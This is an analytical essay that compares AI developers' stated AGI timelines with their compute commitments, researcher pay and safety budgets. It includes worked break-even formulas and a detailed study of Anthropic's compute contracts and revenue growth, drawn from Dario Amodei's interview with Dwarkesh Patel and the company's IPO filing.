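# Do AI labs' pay, data-center spending and safety budgets match their stated AGI timelines?

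## The four signals and how to test whether they agree

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as skilled people. The five developers using the most computing power to try to build it are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google, through Google DeepMind; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. Leaders at several of these companies say publicly that AGI, or something like it, could arrive within a few years.

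Nobody can check a predicted AGI date in advance, and the people who give dates disagree about what would count as AGI. But the companies also sign data-center contracts that run well into the next decade, offer a few researchers pay comparable to that of star athletes, and assign staff and money to making their systems safe. Economists often infer what people want from what they buy, and one can try to infer what companies expect in the same way. A company's revealed belief is what its spending or contracts imply that it expects, if it acts in its own interest. If a chief executive publicly predicts AGI in 2028 but the company spends as though little will change before 2040, either the statement or the spending needs explaining.

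That leaves four signals to compare: stated timelines, compute purchases, researcher pay and safety budgets. They reach different audiences, and labs have a different reason to overstate each one.

### Who sends each signal, and to whom

A stated timeline is the date or probability that a company's leader gives in public for a particular kind of AI system. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging American policymakers and industry to take the national-security risk seriously. Fortune (2026) reported that he said in the essay that very powerful systems might arrive within one to two years. Investors, customers and possible recruits read the same essays. A short timeline makes the product seem more important, helps a company raise money, and attracts researchers who want to help build such systems. Amodei acknowledged the problem in *Machines of Loving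 Grace*, where he wrote that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", a finance phrase for praising what one already owns.

Leaders also have reasons to sound calmer than they are. Warnings of imminent danger invite regulation and may frighten customers, and a company about to sell shares may prefer to look ordinary. Anthropic filed its prospectus, which describes the company to potential shareholders, in October 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi judged that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety, while the business plan still depends on using AI to speed up AI research. This is one critic's reading, but a leader's essay and a prospectus from the same company can differ because they are written for different readers, even if nobody at the company has changed their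 beliefs.

Compute means the chips, data centers and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. A company that builds its own data centers records the cost as capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets. A company that rents signs a compute commitment, a contract to pay for future capacity, often even if the capacity goes unused. Anthropic expects to spend $518 billion on infrastructure over the next decade, and Big Technology's *Anthropic's IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026) reports that the company cannot cancel about 80% of that. Suppliers are the first audience for these commitments because they need firm orders before they build. Investors, rivals and recruits watch too, and a large headline number may help with all of them, so companies have a reason to announce targets and options together with binding orders. The binding orders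 are expensive to fake. Large numbers don't always please investors, however. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), citing Bloomberg, linked weaker demand for OpenAI's shares to its heavy spending on compute.

Perhaps a few hundred people receive these pay offers directly, and everyone else learns about them from the press. Much of the money comes as stock-based compensation, meaning shares or share options that the company records as an expense. These typically vest, or become the employee's own, over four years, so a headline total can be mistaken for a yearly salary. An employer benefits from being known to pay whatever the best people cost, but that reputation also makes the next hire more expensive. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about reported packages of $100 million to $200 million, he said the figures were not accurate by themselves, according to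 TechRepublic's *Meta's Plan is to 'Deliver Personal Superintelligence to Everyone'*.

A safety budget is the staff, compute and money that a company assigns to making its AI systems safe, including any training or sales it gives up for that purpose. The company can use it to gain the trust of regulators, the public and its own employees, and perhaps to get lighter rules. This signal is the easiest to inflate because the company decides what counts as safety work.

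A pause can be a smaller sacrifice than it seems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company restricted work on Astra, its flagship model, in August 2026 after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. In the training work OpenAI analyzed, the chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% over the following week, but researchers gave more chips to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI delayed work on its best model but kept most of the freed chips in use.

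### AGI, powerful AI and the automated AI researcher

Dates from different leaders often refer to different things. OpenAI's 2018 charter, which also calls the timeline uncertain, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, that is a very high bar, since economically valuable work includes nursing and plumbing, which a system confined to a computer can't do. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", with no threshold, so a leader could declare it met years before the charter's. OpenAI has lately put less weight on the term. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasts the charter with a set of 2026 principles in which Sam Altman, the chief executive, gives more space to present concerns.

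Amodei dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI", a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and able to carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks without step-by-step help. It needs no body, though it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer. The chips that trained it could run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition requires much more skill than AGI in the usual sense, that of a laureate rather than a competent professional, and hardly involves physical work. Amodei repeats the definition word for word in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, and argues that any discussion of risk should start by specifying the level of AI in question.

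An automated AI researcher is narrower than either. OpenAI aims to have one by March 2028, and describes it as a system that works "under human supervision" to advance AI research and its own successors, although the phrase suggests a system that does research without people directing it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to work on, and over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Altman's original announcement of both goals, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, began with "We think it is plausible", which is weaker than a forecast.

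These claims can come true at different times, or one without the other. A system could do excellent machine-learning research and be poor at law or sales. AGI might follow within months if that system quickly designed better models, but it could take a long time if the experiments needed more chips than anyone had. OpenAI lists compute as one of the limits on research progress. So a company can hold firmly to March 2028 for an automated researcher without committing to any date for AI that can do work across the whole economy.

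Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did, so it is defined by its effect rather than its skill. Amodei distinguishes it from powerful AI, which he wrote in 2024 could come "as early as 2026", though it could also take much longer. He expects the transformation to take another five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, because even very capable AI would have to wait for cells to grow and for clinical trials to meet legal requirements. For a business, this delay is the diffusion lag, the time between a capability existing and customers paying for it at scale. Someone can therefore consistently expect powerful AI in 2027 and large revenue in 2030.

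### What the companies spend their money on

Knowing the relative size of pay and compute costs helps in interpreting either one. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry, broke down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The amounts are in millions of dollars, and the shares in the last row are calculated from Epoch's numbers.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
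|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including all other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other | (included above) | 86 | 48 |
| Compute as a share of expenses | 70% | 57% | 62% |

MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026. Compute cost 3.8 times as much as staff at MiniMax and 2.7 times as much at Z.ai. For Anthropic, Epoch relied on press reports. It added a reported loss of $5.2 billion to revenue of $4.5 billion to get total expenses, then subtracted reported training costs and the cost of serving users, which it calculated from a reported gross margin of 40%. The $2.9 billion is what remains, so staff cost no more than that and probably a good deal less. Epoch calls its Anthropic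 figures "somewhat speculative". In Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in The Korea Times' *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (2026), compute and infrastructure make up a smaller share of spending, at 58% of operating expenses ($7.33 billion of $12.65 billion).

The ranking holds after the correction. According to the summary of Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%*, compute costs Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai more than salaries, marketing and everything else combined. The summary also puts expenses at two to three times revenue for all three, but Epoch's own table supports that only for Anthropic; MiniMax spent about six times its revenue and Z.ai nearly twelve. Epoch left out OpenAI because reports on its finances are less clear-cut, though Epoch thinks compute was OpenAI's largest cost too. Three companies are a small sample,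 and MiniMax and Z.ai are far smaller than the American labs.

Most research compute goes into trying things out. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which about $500 million paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest went into experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Pay and compute are hard to separate because people decide which experiments to run, and a good decision can save many chip-hours.

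### The size test

Suppose a company is deciding whether to buy one dollar of compute. If demand for its products arrives, the dollar brings in r dollars of revenue. If demand does not arrive, it brings in nothing. Write p for the chance that demand arrives. On average the dollar returns p × r, so buying pays only when p × r is greater than 1, or

p > 1/r.

The chance of demand has to exceed 33% when r is 3 and 67% when r is 1.5. At r = 3, a $10 billion purchase leaves the company $20 billion ahead if demand arrives and $10 billion behind if it does not. On average, the company gains $2 billion if the chance of demand is 40% and loses $1 billion if it is 30%. A company that signs the contract, and acts in its own interest, must therefore put the chance of demand at a third or more. Strictly, r should be calculated from revenue after the costs that come with it, such as commissions to the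 cloud companies that resell the model. Leaving out these costs makes the threshold too low.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute as $0.40 in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) puts it at $1.70 a quarter later. The formula requires a 48% chance of demand at $2.08 and 59% at $1.70. At $0.40 no probability is high enough, so anyone buying then was counting on the ratio to improve. These figures are averages over all compute, including research that earns nothing until a later model goes on sale, so they are only a rough guide to what the next dollar of compute will earn.

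Revenue figures also need care, because companies often quote run-rate revenue, which scales a recent month's or quarter's revenue up to a full year. Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 gives a run rate of about $67 billion, but its revenue over the previous twelve months was only $35 billion.

A company stuck with unwanted capacity can often rent it out or cancel part of the order. If it recovers s dollars of each dollar spent in the bad case, the condition becomes p > (1 − s)/(r − s). With r = 3, recovering half the money lowers the threshold from 33% to 20%. The non-cancellable share of a commitment therefore matters more than the headline amount.

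Also, p is the chance of demand, and demand does not require AGI. Suppose a company sees a 20% chance of AGI during the life of a contract, and thinks demand is 90% likely if AGI comes and 40% likely if it does not. Its overall chance of demand is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50%. A rival that rules out AGI puts the chance of demand at 40%. At r = 3, both companies buy. An outsider can tell them apart by their purchases only when r is between 2 and 2.5, which puts the threshold between 40% and 50%.

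Small purchases are even harder to interpret. A company with $15 billion in the bank that gives demand a 50% chance at r = 3 would maximize its expected profit by buying without limit, but if it signed for $40 billion, it would go bankrupt half the time. Amodei has called compute his company's greatest business dilemma and warned against buying too much, according to Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder* (2026), and a company can be that cautious even if its p is high. Chip shortages and reluctant lenders also limit purchases. The size test can therefore give a lower bound on a company's optimism but not an upper bound.

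### The date test

The date test compares the length of a contract with the date by which a lab says it expects AGI. If a chief executive expects AGI by the end of 2028 and the company leases a data center from the start of 2027 to the end of 2036, two years of the lease fall before that date and eight after it. That may or may not be a mismatch, depending on whether the data center will be worth more or less once AGI exists.

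Compute would probably be worth more. By Amodei's definition of powerful AI, the chips that trained it can go on to run millions of copies of it, so a company that expected this would want as many chips as possible for as long as possible. Long leases fit short timelines quite well, but they also fit a forecast of steady growth in ordinary software sales, so the length of a compute contract is weak evidence of which one a company expects.

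Delivery dates are more informative. If the same lease supplied a tenth of its capacity before the end of 2028 and the rest from 2030, the company would be preparing for the big demand to come after 2030. But delivery dates also depend on construction time. Anthropic's filing refers to capacity bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a contract signed in late 2026 can hardly supply much before 2028, whatever the buyer believes.

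Short timelines are, by contrast, a reason to commit less future pay to human labor. An employer that expects an automated researcher in 2028 but grants shares in 2026 that vest until 2030 is promising two years of pay for work it may no longer need, assuming the grant is only payment for work.

All this assumes that the stated date is a central estimate, which it often isn't. "Plausible by 2028" could mean a 30% chance, and a ten-year contract may then exist mainly to cover the 70% chance that AGI hasn't arrived by that date. A contract conflicts with a date only if the speaker thought AGI was very likely by then, and few leaders give a probability.

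### The pay test

Suppose a company spends C dollars a year on compute, and one researcher can make that compute go x% further, for example by finding a more efficient training method or stopping a doomed experiment early. That researcher is worth up to x% of C a year to the company. If C is $20 billion and x is 1, that is up to $200 million a year.

A company pays the full amount only if a rival would otherwise pay nearly as much. If the next-highest bidder has a compute budget of $5 billion, the same 1% is worth $50 million to that bidder, and the bidding may stop soon after that. The employer also has to guess x before hiring. If one hire in ten delivers the 1% and the others deliver nothing, each is worth $20 million on average. A hire may be worth more, though, because a better method can keep saving compute in later years, at least until competitors learn it.

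The calculation doesn't depend on AGI. It requires only a large C and a belief that good researchers differ from merely competent ones, and C has been growing very fast. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, so a 1% improvement was worth $73 million. By the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at an annualized rate of close to $40 billion, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and the same 1% was worth about $400 million. The ceiling on what a researcher could reasonably earn rose more than fivefold in about a year, and would have done so even if no one's view of AGI had changed.

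AI companies reason this way too. Zuckerberg told The Information that high pay for the best AI researchers was "actually still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centers. The technology writer Siegler also quotes him as saying that a company spending hundreds of billions on compute should do "whatever it takes" to get the 50 or 70 top researchers it needs. Hypothetically, 70 people at $100 million a year each would cost $7 billion. If the company spends $100 billion a year on compute, the team pays for itself by making that compute 7% more productive, which seems plausible.

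Compute also helps labs recruit, since researchers want chips for their experiments. Zuckerberg cited Meta's compute per researcher as a reason to join. So large compute budgets both push pay up and attract the researchers who receive it.

Pay and compute are therefore not independent evidence about what a company expects. Suppose an observer puts the chance that a company expects AGI soon at 50%. She learns that it has bought an enormous amount of compute, which she thinks is twice as likely if the company expects AGI soon than if it doesn't. Her estimate rises to 67%. She then reads that the company has offered a $100 million pay package. If she treats this as independent evidence of the same strength, her estimate rises to 80%. But if any company with that much compute would offer the same package, she should stay at 67%. Pay adds evidence only where it exceeds what the compute budget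 explains, or where the contract terms are informative in some other way.

In 2025, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams* gave an investor's explanation of the price of talent, arguing that compute had become more abundant, that talent was now the bottleneck, and that short, liquid employment contracts let anyone poach anyone at any time. The point about contracts holds up better than the one about abundance, because by April 2026, according to Axios, the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand even at record spending. The pay test doesn't depend on compute being plentiful, since people who can get more out of each chip are worth more when chips are scarce.

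### Other reasons to spend

The tests assume that a company weighs only its own gains and losses, but rivalry breaks that assumption. Everyone in the industry feels as if they are in a race, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), some to beat competitors and some just to take in money quickly. Suppose that when demand arrives, a company that stayed out also loses one dollar of existing business to rivals for every dollar it did not spend. The threshold in the size test then falls from 1/r to 1/(r + 1), or from 33% to 25% at r = 3. Because the spending also insures the company against that loss, it implies less confidence than an outsider would infer.

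Fear of missing out can drive spending without any such calculation. A board may see competitors ordering chips and conclude that those companies have information it lacks. If five companies copy one another's optimism, their five orders amount to roughly one piece of evidence.

Until now, venture capital firms, sovereign wealth funds and large technology companies have funded the AI race, according to the Korea Times. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) puts the largest laboratories' planned infrastructure at tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far beyond their current profits. Even large technology companies now need outside capital. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that capex exceeds cash flow from operations at Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle, and that those four and Microsoft together spent $230 billion in the third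 quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier.

Borrowing lowers the chance of demand at which a purchase is worthwhile for the company. Suppose a company puts up 40 cents of each dollar and borrows the other 60, repaying 70 cents if demand arrives and nothing if it goes bankrupt. At r = 3, it keeps $2.30 if demand arrives, so it expects to gain from buying whenever the chance of demand is above about 17%. The lender needs to think demand is about 86% likely, or hold some other security. An outsider may therefore learn more about the lender's beliefs than the borrower's from a purchase made with borrowed money.

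Finally, much of the compute has uses that don't depend on AGI, so a company can order many chips without considering AGI at all. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI at 10% to 15%. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which includes renting capacity to other firms, and outside estimates for mid-2025 attributed roughly half of Meta's to the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements.

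Above some level of spending, though, ordinary business reasons such as cloud rentals and advertising are no longer enough of an explanation, and Epoch's estimates give some idea of where that level is. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total grew threefold. OpenAI could do this by taking a larger share of the total, but its share can't grow forever. In Epoch's illustration, if the top two labs start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples, they hold about 80% within five years. After that, fourfold growth would require capex to more than double every year from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. If a lab signed binding contracts today for growth at that pace into the 2030s, ordinary business reasons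 would be hard-pressed to explain them.

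## Anthropic: short timelines and limited compute purchases

Dario Amodei expects AI more capable than Nobel laureates within a few years, yet he has refused to buy as much compute as that forecast seems to warrant. He defended this choice at length in February 2026, and Anthropic's stock-market filing that October included figures that can be used to check his argument.

### Amodei's dates

Amodei's dates have slipped by about a year since 2024. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he named 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI. In January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still wrote that it could be one to two years away. A month later, in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Dwarkesh Patel it was "more like a 50/50 thing" that the country of geniuses in a data center would exist within one to two years, or maybe one to three.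 He put the odds of it existing within ten years at 90% at one point and "99%, 95%" at another.

Amodei's odds are more spread out than the headline dates suggest. If the chance is 50% by early 2029 and 95% by early 2036, he sees a 45% chance that it will take between three and ten years. In the same interview he claimed "very high conviction" that it would happen within a few years, which fits these odds only if "a few" can mean five or six. Anthropic's forecast was firmer than his. Patel reminded him that the company had predicted systems of this kind by late 2026 or early 2027.

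His remaining doubt about the ten-year forecast included about five percentage points for shocks, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and another five for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He was more confident about programming, where a computer can test the answer, and expected that in one or two years AI would do a software engineer's tasks from start to finish.

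### Patel's question and Amodei's answer

Two months before the interview, Amodei had presented Anthropic's approach to compute as more responsible than its competitors'. This caution seemed rational to Patel only for someone with longer timelines than Amodei's. He argued that a system that can do whatever a Nobel laureate can do would be worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expects one soon should want the biggest data center available.

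Amodei replied that he was fairly sure about the technology and much less sure when the money would follow. Trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after the country of geniuses arrives, or possibly five, although he doubted it would take that long. He expected a lag because new technology takes time to spread. A start-up can adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, months before a large food company does, because the food company's lawyers and security staff have to approve it and its executives have to justify the cost to managers below them. New medicines spread even more slowly. Covid vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and health workers are still trying to eradicate polio decades after the vaccine appeared.

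Patel had already called this kind of argument "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He argued that AI workers should be easier to hire than people, because an AI can read a company's files in minutes and a firm can copy a model it has already vetted. Companies hire people all the time and pay them roughly $50 trillion a year. If they don't hire AI on that scale, he suspected, the models still lack something. Amodei agreed that AGI had not arrived. He expected AI to spread faster than any earlier technology, but not instantly.

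Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, he said, reaching $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. Building and reserving a data center takes a year or two, so at the start of 2026, with annualized revenue of about $10 billion, he had to decide how much compute to have in 2027. Two more years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Buying enough compute to match that would cost $1 trillion a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save the company from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth, or tenfold growth that came a year late, would also ruin the company.

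Anthropic buys enough compute to support revenue in the hundreds of billions, and accepts that it may have to turn customers away. Amodei thought the company could take some risk because it sells mainly to businesses, which offer steadier demand and better margins than consumers. He had the impression that some other labs had never "written down the spreadsheet".

### Patel's objections

Patel disputed that a country of geniuses would have to wait for customers. He said they could start their own companies if JPMorgan or Moderna didn't want them. He argued that clinical trials would slow them less than people think, since most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and better scientists would presumably pick better drugs. A lab could also use them for AI research, which needs no outside permission. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would gain much more than $300 billion.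 Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded some gain but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

Patel then said that even on the longest version of the forecast, in which the geniuses took three years, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029, and that it did not seem to be building toward that. Amodei answered with figures for the whole industry, measured by the electrical power data centers draw. He estimated that it would build 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, 30 to 40 in 2027, 100 in 2028 and 300 in 2029, roughly tripling each year. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, he said, this comes to multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029. His total is correct if each year's building adds to what already exists. The industry would then have added 140 to 155 gigawatts by the end of 2028, costing $1.4 trillion to $2.3 trillion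 a year, and about three times as much by the end of 2029.

But an industry total doesn't show what one company expects. Patel supposed that Anthropic also tripled its compute every year and reached 10 gigawatts by 2027 or 2028, costing $100 billion a year. Amodei said these numbers were too small and declined to give the right ones.

Patel also asked why Anthropic had told investors it would be profitable from 2028, just when it might have geniuses to invest in. Amodei said that profit in this business mostly reflects forecasting errors, because a lab buys compute before it knows what demand will be. If demand exceeds the forecast, customers use chips that the lab had meant for research, and it makes money. If demand falls short, the lab has plenty of chips for research but loses money. Patel asked why a lab that believed in fast progress wouldn't spend more on research. Amodei said that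 returns to research compute are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase brings roughly the same improvement. Raising research from 50% to 70% of the budget multiplies its compute by 1.4, which brings only about 15% of the improvement from a tenfold increase. The money might do more good if spent on better engineers.

In the end Patel accepted Amodei's compute purchases because he doubted Amodei's forecast and thought the country of geniuses was a long way off. He told Amodei that the purchases would suit someone who expected trillions in value only after ten years. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to have trillions of dollars in revenue before 2030. In his slowest plausible case, the geniuses would arrive in 2028, with revenue in the low hundreds of billions, and it would take two more years to reach the trillions.

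### What the risk of ruin explains

Amodei gave Patel a simplified model of a lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute. Half of the compute serves customers and brings in $150 billion of revenue, and the other half trains models, so the lab makes a $50 billion profit. If we count only the serving compute, the size test's r (revenue per dollar of compute) is 3, and the purchase breaks even if demand has a 33% chance of appearing. But customers would leave a lab that stopped improving its models, so the revenue also depends on the training compute. If we count both halves, r is 1.5 and the break-even chance is 67%.

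The 33% threshold applies to a lab that already has a good model and is deciding whether to rent more chips to serve it. A lab deciding how big to be in two years has to buy both kinds of compute, so its threshold is 67%. Patel was asking about the second decision. If Amodei thought both the technology and the demand were 50% likely, those odds would justify the first purchase but not the second, even ignoring the risk of bankruptcy. But demand can also come without a country of geniuses, so he presumably put its chance above 50%.

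His trillion-dollar example pairs $1 trillion of compute with $1 trillion of revenue, but his model needs only $667 billion of compute for that much revenue. A lab that spent $667 billion on compute and earned $800 billion would still make a profit of $133 billion. Larger revenue shortfalls are more dangerous. In the table, the lab commits to spending $667 billion a year for five years from the end of 2027, its chips can support at most $1 trillion of annual revenue, and its revenue each year equals its run rate at the start of that year. Amounts are in billions of dollars and ignore interest, salaries and the aging of the chips.

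| Revenue growth from $10 billion at the start of 2026 | Run rate at the end of 2027 | Deepest cumulative loss | Result after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | 1,000 | none | +1,667 |
| Fivefold a year | 250 | 417 | +917 |
| Tenfold a year, one year late | 100 | 567 | +767 |
| Threefold a year | 90 | 973 | −163 |

In both of the cases Amodei worried about, fivefold growth and a year's delay, the purchase would bankrupt the company even though it would be profitable over the life of the contract. The lab would make more than $750 billion if it could borrow $417 billion to $567 billion at the start. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. So for errors of this size, his defense depends entirely on the risk of bankruptcy and the assumption that lenders would not carry the company through. With threefold growth a year or a two-year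 delay, the purchase would lose money even with unlimited credit.

The most a lab can safely spend on compute is its cash plus the revenue it would have in the bad case. With $132 billion in cash and $100 billion of revenue if growth comes a year late, the limit is $232 billion a year, which is consistent with Amodei's "hundreds of billions, not trillions". This calculation doesn't include the chance of powerful AI, so two labs with the same cash and the same bad case would buy the same amount even if one put that chance at 50% and the other at 80%, as long as neither was willing to risk the company's survival. Only near-certainty would change the amount, and Amodei's own odds for the next three years are not that high.

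Nobody could have sold Anthropic that much compute anyway. At the prices Amodei gave, $667 billion a year is 44 to 67 gigawatts, at least as much as he expected the whole industry to build in 2026 and 2027 together. He made the same point about Patel's $10 trillion. But this doesn't settle whether Anthropic should have bought, say, twice as much as it did.

### What Anthropic has signed

In December 2025, Amodei said that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's compute spending has still grown quickly. It spent $7.33 billion in 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). Compute cost about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads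 Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

The commitments for future years are far larger. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, left the overall total blank, but Tom's Hardware collected the individual deals. TPUs are Google's AI chips. Nscale and Lambda are smaller cloud companies that rent out Nvidia chips, and SpaceXAI is another name for xAI.

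| Supplier | Amount, billions of dollars | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of TPUs) | about 161 | five-year leases, starting in 2026 and 2027 | only on default |
| Google | at least 114.5 | to July 2033 | only if Google breaches the contract |
| TPU providers, including Google | 125–150, estimated | delivery 2028–2031 | terms not stated |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | into 2029 | on 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
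| Amazon | at least 110 | to April 2036 | only if Amazon breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | at least 44.9 | to May 2033 | only for breach or missed delivery |
| Nscale | up to 44.6 | into 2033 | only for breach or missed targets |
| Lambda | about 41.3 | into 2034 | partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site |
| AMD | over 20, not fixed | from 2027 | only if AMD breaches the contract |

Totals in the press range from about $450 billion to $900 billion, mainly because they count different things. The lowest, from the Wall Street Journal (quoted by thezvi), covers cloud contracts over seven to ten years. It is based on a draft of the prospectus in which some deals were still smaller, including Microsoft's at $31 billion. Tom's Hardware added up every deal in the table and got $782 billion to $807 billion, mixing minimum payments, maximum payments and estimates. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures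 to figure out Anthropic's business*, report a New York Times tally with the same upper limit.

A week after the first filing, Anthropic gave its own total, which Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports as $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September 30. By November 10 the total was $900.9 billion. It extends to 2045, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), so it isn't directly comparable with the earlier $518 billion, which covered a decade. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports that the total leaves out $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under deals with no fixed dollar commitment, and that the filing's formal table of contractual obligations contains only about $320 billion.

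The payment dates matter more than the total. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months from October 2027, or $117 billion a year. After 2030 the average falls to about $30 billion a year. These figures cover only contracts signed so far. Anthropic usually buys 12 to 18 months ahead, so it will probably sign more for 2029 and 2030.

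At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, $117 billion a year pays for 8 to 12 gigawatts, which is close to the figure Patel guessed and Amodei called too small. Anthropic's revenue run rate was $81 billion at the end of October 2026, so a 44% increase would pay for the compute, and roughly doubling it would also cover partners' commissions, salaries and other costs. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) says that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments, and a doubling would reach the bottom of that range. A company that expected good growth in ordinary software sales and never thought about AGI could therefore have signed the same contracts.

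Anthropic also has more room for error than Amodei's talk of ruin implies. If revenue stayed at $81 billion and the compute bill rose to $117 billion a year, the $132 billion that Anthropic held in June would cover the $36 billion gap for more than three years. Other costs would shorten that a good deal, but Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports a share sale and private placement in November that together raised $107.3 billion, most of it for the company. Anthropic's easiest contract to cancel, with SpaceXAI, costs about $37 billion a year at full delivery, roughly the size of the gap. Anthropic can end it in 2027 with three months' notice, which would cost roughly $9 billion. A buyer afraid of ruin would want contracts like that for the last part of its capacity.

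In fairness to Amodei, Anthropic was much smaller when it made most of these decisions. Its minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, were about $55 billion at the end of 2025 and $265.6 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. Both figures are between five and six times annualized revenue at the time, using $10 billion for the end of 2025 and the second quarter's pace of $46 billion for June 2026. Anthropic's purchases grew with its revenue, as Amodei told Patel they would. His timeline barely changed over those six months, so it can't explain the increase.

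### Did the demand arrive?

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $10 billion at the start of 2026. Tenfold growth over the year would have brought it to $68 billion by the end of October and $100 billion by the end of December. The actual October figure was $81 billion, up from $71 billion a month earlier, so Anthropic is ahead of the growth path that Amodei refused to bet on. Two more months at October's growth rate would bring annualized revenue to about $105 billion.

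Most of the lead dates from the spring. Revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the slowdown, which thezvi attributes to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to rivals'. If the third quarter's 47% growth continued for a year, revenue would multiply by 4.6. At October's growth rate, it would multiply by 4.9. Both are slightly below the fivefold growth that Amodei said would bankrupt a company that had planned for tenfold. If October's growth rate continued, the revenue run rate would reach about $510 billion at the end of 2027, half of the $1 trillion in his hypothetical.

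Demand could also fall before the contracts end. Muppidi and Hirsch note that five customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can leave at any time. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Some of these customers were probably rival labs training their own models on Claude's answers.

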